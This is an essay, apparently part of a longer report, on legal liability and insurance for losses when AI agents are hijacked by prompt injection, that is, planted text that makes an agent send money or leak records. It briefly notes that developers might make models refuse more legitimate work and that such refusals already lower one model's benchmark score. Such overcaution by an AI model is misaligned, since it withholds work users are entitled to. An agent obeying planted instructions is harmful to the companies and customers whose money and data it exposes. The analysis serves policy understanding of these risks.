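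In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argues for strict liability, under which the developer of a leading model pays for the harm the model causes even if the developer was careful. Under negligence, a court can usually hold a developer liable only for omitting a known precaution. A strictly liable developer would also gain from inventing better precautions, which matters when existing defences are incomplete.

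Opponents of developer liability argue that developers can't control what others do with their models. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix*, which criticises a New York bill, compares developer liability to making car manufacturers pay whenever a criminal misuses a car. The comparison suits jailbreaks better than indirect prompt injection. Someone who jailbreaks a model is misusing it, but a customer who asks a banking assistant for a list of transactions is using it as intended, even if a stranger has hidden instructions in the text the assistant reads.

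Developers might also respond to liability by making models refuse more legitimate work. Such refusals already lower Claude Opus 5's score on one benchmark. A developer that expected to pay for every loss might refuse to supply small deployers, or restrict its models to products it controlled.

Open-weight models are harder still, because their developers can't withdraw or retrain copies that others have downloaded. The institute's strict-liability bill would hold these developers responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release. But the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American judgment against those companies may be hard to enforce. Strict liability could therefore burden American developers of open models the most while doing little about the models criminals are most likely to use.

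The same bill exempts deployers. That makes sense for a catastrophe that no deployer could have prevented, but as a general rule for language attacks it would remove the shops' reason to limit refunds. The institute's product-liability bill is better suited to ordinary thefts, because it could make developers, distributors and deployers each liable for a share that reflects their contribution to the harm.

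Under joint and several liability, which that bill permits, the victim can collect the whole sum from any liable party, and the parties then divide it among themselves. If a court finds a deployer 80% responsible for a $100,000 loss and the model maker 20%, and the deployer is bankrupt, the model maker pays the full $100,000. This protects the victim but gives lawyers a reason to sue the richest company, even if its share of the fault is small.

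Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act takes nearly the opposite approach. It would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published how they had trained and tested their models, including known weaknesses. According to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, a developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or failed to update the documents within 30 days of discovering a flaw. Buyers would learn more about security, but developers would have less to lose from poor security. The bill applies only when professionals use the AI, so it would not cover a bank customer's assistant.

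To divide a loss according to how much each party contributed to it, a court would need evidence of what text the agent read, whether the model maker had seen similar attacks, and what limits the deployer had set. Deployers are best placed to keep the text, but their logs often leave it out. Unless the law requires them to keep it, they may prefer not to hold evidence that could be used against them.

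## Can the loss be insured?

A company can buy insurance that expressly covers AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. Most companies still rely on older policies written with hackers and deceived employees in mind. There seems to be no public record of an insurer paying or refusing a claim for a prompt injection, so it is uncertain how those policies apply.

### Which policy might pay

Suppose planted text makes a company's agent send $500,000 to a thief and email him a file of customer records. Four kinds of business insurance might cover part of the loss.

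| Policy | What it normally covers | Problem when an agent was hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Investigation, recovery, lost business, and claims over leaked data | Often requires unauthorised access or another security failure |
| Crime | Stolen money and property | Often requires a break-in to a computer system, or an employee whom a thief deceived |
| Professional liability | Clients' claims over faulty work or technology | Doesn't replace the company's own stolen money |
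| General liability | Injuries, damage to physical property, and some other harms such as defamation | Stolen money and data usually fall outside all of these |

The company would probably claim on its cyber policy for the records and its crime policy for the money. But most companies don't have a separate crime policy, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some cyber policies also cover fraudulent payments, but the insurer Coalition warns that others don't.

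Even the claim for the records could fail. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies assume a specific security event caused the loss. But an agent can cause a loss by using access the company deliberately gave it. In the example, the agent logged in with valid credentials, opened a file it was allowed to open, and sent an email, which is its job. The insurer could say nobody gained unauthorised access, and the company could reply that the thief had no permission to control its agent. The same disagreement arises over whether planting text is a computer crime.

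A lawyer who represents policyholders calls prompt injection a prime example of a new grey area in Lowenstein Sandler's *Deepfakes and Insurance Policy Hot Takes* (2025), because it can expose data without any breach. Leung, Zhang and colleagues also treat coverage as an open question in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). They expect most such claims to remain cyber claims, since cyber insurers already handle stolen data and have gradually accepted other new attacks, including ransomware.

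### What courts decided about fraudulent emails

The nearest precedents are American lawsuits over employees who sent money because of a fraudulent email. Federal appeals courts reached different results, partly because the policies were worded differently.

| Case | What happened | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Apache v. Great American* (2016) | An oil company paid about $7 million to a false supplier's account after a phone call and an email | Insurer won | The email was incidental to payments the company chose to make |
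| *Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal Insurance* (2017) | An accounting firm made two transfers of nearly $100,000 each after emails from a client's hijacked account | Insurer won | Sending an email isn't a break-in, and a request for payment isn't like malicious code |
| *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018) | A software company sent $4.8 million after emails that seemed to come from its president | Company won | Code that disguised the sender had interfered with the email system |
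| *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018) | A manufacturer sent about $834,000 to someone posing as its supplier | Company won | The policy covered using a computer to cause a transfer fraudulently, and didn't require hacking |
| *Mississippi Silicon v. Axis* (2021) | A manufacturer sent more than $1 million to someone posing as its supplier | Company received only $100,000 | Employees knew about the payments, so the $1 million computer-fraud cover didn't apply |

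The court in *Taylor & Lieberman* distinguished an email from malicious code. Planted text resembles both, because it is ordinary language but a machine acts on it without a person deciding to. A company could argue that such text is equivalent to malicious code when an agent reads it. The insurer would answer that the agent merely read an email and made a mistake.

The *Mississippi Silicon* policy covered up to $1 million for transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent, but only up to $100,000 for payments by deceived employees. Under such a policy, if an AI agent pays a thief and no employee knows, the company might have a better claim to the higher limit than if the thief had fooled its accountant. But if an employee approved the payment without reading it properly, the company might get only $100,000, so requiring employees to approve payments as a precaution against theft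 could reduce the payout.

The insurer could also argue that the agent's knowledge and consent count as the company's. A policy that covers only the deception of employees may not cover the deception of an AI agent. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) mentions a property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to take out a special policy instead.

Two other cases are in some ways closer to an attack on an AI agent, because the fraud worked on an automated system. In *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), a health insurer lost $18 million to false medical bills, many of which its computers had paid automatically. New York's highest court ruled that cover for fraudulent entry of data protected against hackers, not against false content submitted by authorised users. That reasoning would weaken the insurance claim of a company whose agent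 was deceived by an ordinary email.

In *InComm v. Great American* (2018), callers exploited a flaw in an automated telephone system to redeem prepaid cards more than once, causing a loss of $11.4 million. A federal appeals court agreed that they had used a computer, but ruled that the loss didn't result directly from that use because several steps came between the calls and the final payments. An insurer could make this argument less easily if an AI agent sent the money immediately.

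### What insurers are excluding

Many American insurers base their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and CG 35 08 applies to product liability. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, so it covers every language model.

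These exclusions change little for thefts of money, which general liability policies seldom covered anyway. They matter more if a language attack causes physical damage. Suppose planted text makes an agent switch off the cooling in a warehouse and ruins a customer's goods. The insurer could argue that the damage arose out of generative AI, while the warehouse operator could argue that it arose out of sabotage. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects many disputes over the scope of the new exclusions. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

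The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Berkley wrote it for policies that include professional liability, so the exclusion could remove cover for a client's claim over a hijacked agent. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with the public wording of 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that Berkley's wording excluded 39 of the threats, while the ISO forms excluded only three. However, they deliberately read the ISO forms narrowly, and they warn that the forms may exclude far more in practice.

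More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. The exclusions have begun to appear on some policies, but Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) notes that nobody will know how common they are until companies renew their policies.

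Cyber insurers have mostly tried to clarify their policies rather than exclude AI. The insurer QBE told reporters that its cyber policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. This reassures a company whose agent installs ransomware, but is less helpful if the agent emails a contract to a competitor, which the insurer might not consider a conventional incident. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

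Some insurers cover AI losses but cap the payout. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* describes these caps, as well as clauses that require companies to disclose how they use and supervise AI. A company that forgot to disclose an AI agent under such a clause might lose its cover altogether.

### Policies written for AI

A small market offers explicit cover for AI failures. The table lists some of the main products.

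| Product | Limit | What it covers or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Up to $50 million | Harm from AI agents, including data leaks; tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| Armilla AI | Up to $25 million | Liability for errors by models and agents |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | The underlying policy sets the limit | Data poisoning and some legal claims, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
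| Munich Re aiSure | Set by contract | Pays when a model performs worse than an agreed standard |

None of these insurers seems to publish its premiums. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative-AI cover. The survey measures demand for this cover but not the cost of providing it.

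The AXA XL product would not help a company that only uses someone else's model, such as ChatGPT. Most deployers are in that position, including many of those most exposed to planted text. An aiSure contract that guaranteed a model's accuracy at screening mortgage applications might also pay nothing if an attacker made the model leak one, because the model's accuracy would not have changed.

Estimates of how much cover exists differ widely. Leung and colleagues found 461 combinations of threat and product on which insurers had taken a public position, and classed 52.7% as covered. But a Geneva Association table, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, shows that conventional policies exclude 90 of 112 combinations of risk and policy type. Leung and colleagues included the new AI insurance products and accepted insurers' marketing claims about coverage, so they regard their percentage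 as an upper limit.

Insurers also don't necessarily cover the most common problems. A companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents found that seven insurance products covered model drift, a gradual decline in accuracy, but it recorded no incidents of drift. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent kind of incident. Policies mostly neither promise nor exclude cover for attacks that run up a victim's AI bill.

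Insurers may already have prompt injection claims recorded as other kinds of loss. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI losses are often recorded as cyber, directors' liability or product liability losses, and that most insurers aren't yet equipped to track them. Allianz says it is monitoring AI claims worth millions of euros. Its examples include a truck crash and lawsuits over exaggerated statements about AI, but none involving planted text.

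### Too little data to set a price

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often losses will occur and how large they will be, then adds its expenses and a return for investors. For ordinary fires or car crashes, it can base those estimates on decades of claims. AIUC and Armilla had sold AI liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues studied the market, and no AI insurer in the study had published detailed loss records.

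Suppose an insurer covers 100 similar companies for a year and receives no claims. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true claim rate could still be as high as about 3% a year. If each loss costs $100,000, the average claims cost per company could be between almost nothing and $3,000. After 10,000 company-years without a claim, the upper limit would be $30. But by then the companies would have replaced their models and given their agents new powers, so the early years might be of little use for predicting the next year's claims.

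Armilla argues that it can test a model and estimate its chance of failure without years of claims data (Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). This is plausible for accidental errors, because a tester can try the model on the kind of work it will do. To estimate the risk of attacks, the tester also has to predict what an adversary will try. In the earlier tests of Meta-SecAlign, adaptive attacks succeeded about 36 times as often as fixed ones, so an insurer that tested only fixed attacks could set its premium far too low.

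Even a perfect test measures only the chance that an attempt works. The insurer also needs to know how many attempts to expect, and the public record of language attacks is too patchy to show that.

### When one flaw hits everyone

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. Claims would average $1 million a year.

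If the losses are independent, an insurer receives about ten claims in a typical year, give or take three. With $2 million available, it could therefore pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years.

If all 1,000 companies use the same model and one flaw hits them all at once, the average is still $1 million, but there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of a $100 million bill. To be sure of paying, the insurer needs $100 million.

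This difference greatly affects the premium. Suppose each dollar the insurer keeps available costs eight cents a year, because investors could earn more elsewhere. Ignoring other expenses, the premium per company is

(expected claims + 8% × money held) ÷ number of companies

This is $1,160 if losses are independent and $9,000 if they come from one shared flaw. Few companies would pay $9,000 to insure against an average loss of $1,000. The insurer could charge less and hold less money, but then it couldn't pay in the year when everyone claimed.

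The second case is deliberately extreme. A flaw in a model causes no loss until an attacker delivers a text that exploits it, and the result then depends on each company's filters and payment limits. Suppose instead that a serious flaw has a 5% chance of appearing in a given year and leads to losses at a fifth of the companies. The average loss is still $1 million, but a bad year now costs about $20 million and the premium falls to $2,600.

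An insurer could also spread its policyholders across different models. If a quarter of them used each of four models with independent flaws, a single flaw in the extreme case would cost $25 million instead of $100 million. But some attacks work on models from several companies, and the insurer may not know which model a customer uses, especially when it is built into another company's product.

Leung and colleagues consider this shared dependence on a few models the only new obstacle to insuring AI. A hurricane can also hit thousands of customers, but insurers can measure its strength and map its path. They have no agreed scale for measuring a flaw in a model, and the flaw can affect every company that uses the model. None of the products in their study covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers.

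CSIS overstates the difference between AI and conventional cyber losses when it argues that conventional losses are easier to contain because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. It also compares a shared model flaw to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to one security product disrupted companies around the world. Cyber insurers have continued to sell cover despite that danger, but they limit what they pay. According to Claims Journal, some in the industry are now discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations.

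### Can insurers make companies safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier refund example, a shop paid $15,000 a year for staff to approve large refunds, which prevented $78,000 in losses. If an insurer covered every loss and charged the same premium with or without the approvals, the shop would save $15,000 by dropping them. If the shop had to pay 20% of each loss itself, dropping them would cost it $15,600, which is $600 more than it would save, so it would have a small incentive to keep them.

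An insurer can also charge careful companies less, but only if it knows which ones are careful. Companies that expect to be attacked have more reason to buy cover, and they may not admit to weak defences. CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI, and reports that insurers currently can't verify how a customer uses AI.

In a 2025 study summarised by CSIS, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the security scholar Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required few precautions, and enforced those inconsistently. An insurer that demanded expensive precautions risked losing customers to a less demanding rival. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers may also have helped to finance more attacks.

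Questionnaires are a weak tool if nobody checks the answers until a claim arrives. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had wrongly said it used a second login step throughout its systems. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The lawsuit may have made other companies answer more carefully, but requiring a second login step hadn't protected this one.

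Insurers' usual questions may also miss the risks that matter for AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to insurers, so she has an interest in showing that existing questionnaires fall short. But the claim is plausible for attacks that use planted text, because neither a second login step nor a software patch stops an agent from following instructions in a malicious email.

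AIUC is trying a stricter approach that would combine a safety standard, audits and insurance (Fortune's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in areas such as security, privacy and reliability (ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?*). Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained a policy after its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, including prompt injections.

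Such testing gives an insurer better information than a questionnaire. But even a perfect score wouldn't prove that attacks are unprofitable, just as the 6,000 failed attempts on an email assistant didn't. AIUC has a financial reason to demand effective precautions if it bears part of the losses, but it also wants companies to pass so that they will buy its policies. ElevenLabs, which received a certificate, also helped write the standard. There seems to be no independent evidence yet that certified agents suffer fewer losses.

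A certificate for a voice agent also can't guarantee how each customer sets it up. One customer might let the agent answer questions about opening hours, while another lets it issue refunds. Insurers might therefore do better to start with restrictions they can easily check, such as a limit on payments. In the earlier budget example, such a limit reduced a firm's expected loss by 90%. An insurer could offer a large discount for it without estimating how often attacks on the model succeed.

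The most dangerous agents are also fairly easy to recognise. They can read private data, take in material from strangers, and send messages out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities blocks this route for stealing data. Leung and colleagues found no insurer that publicly priced this combination, but suggest that insurers ask about it before offering cover. Insurers could also require companies to keep the text their agents read, which would help to settle claims and gradually supply the missing loss data.

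### The case for a public backstop

Private insurers have been unwilling to bear some shared risks alone. The US government has backed insurance for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002, and Britain set up a pool for terrorism insurance in 1993. In a typical government backstop, private insurers pay losses up to a set limit and the government pays some or all of the rest.

Suppose that in the extreme example the insurer pays the first $10 million and the government pays the other $90 million. The insurer's expected claims fall to $100,000 a year, and keeping $10 million available costs it $800,000 a year, so it could charge $900 per company instead of $9,000. The government would pay an average of $900,000 a year, or another $900 per company. The total of $1,800 is still far below $9,000, because a government can borrow after a disaster instead of keeping the money ready.

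If the government doesn't charge for its share, taxpayers subsidise companies that use AI, including those that take few precautions. Model makers would also have less reason to fix shared weaknesses if their customers no longer bore the full loss. Leung and colleagues rate a government backstop as the option with the most moral hazard and say it would need deductibles and rules against free-riding.

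It would also be hard to decide when the government should pay. CSIS points out that the American nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator. An attack on a widely used model, by contrast, could cause small losses at thousands of companies, and each might have a different explanation. Somebody would have to certify that the losses came from the same flaw, but many victims may not have kept the text that fooled their agents.

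CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop in stages, after the government has begun to collect data on AI incidents. Leung and colleagues expect simpler arrangements to come first, such as companies using more than one model maker or pooling with similar companies to insure each other. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. AIUC would profit from that market. No language attack has yet caused a publicly known loss close to the limits already on sale.

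The danger of a shared loss will grow if more companies let agents move money, but governments can start collecting data before a disaster happens. A common form for reporting claims, with a separate entry for planted text, would cost little and show whether private insurers need help. If governments adopted a permanent guarantee before they had that data, they could commit taxpayers to a risk of unknown size.
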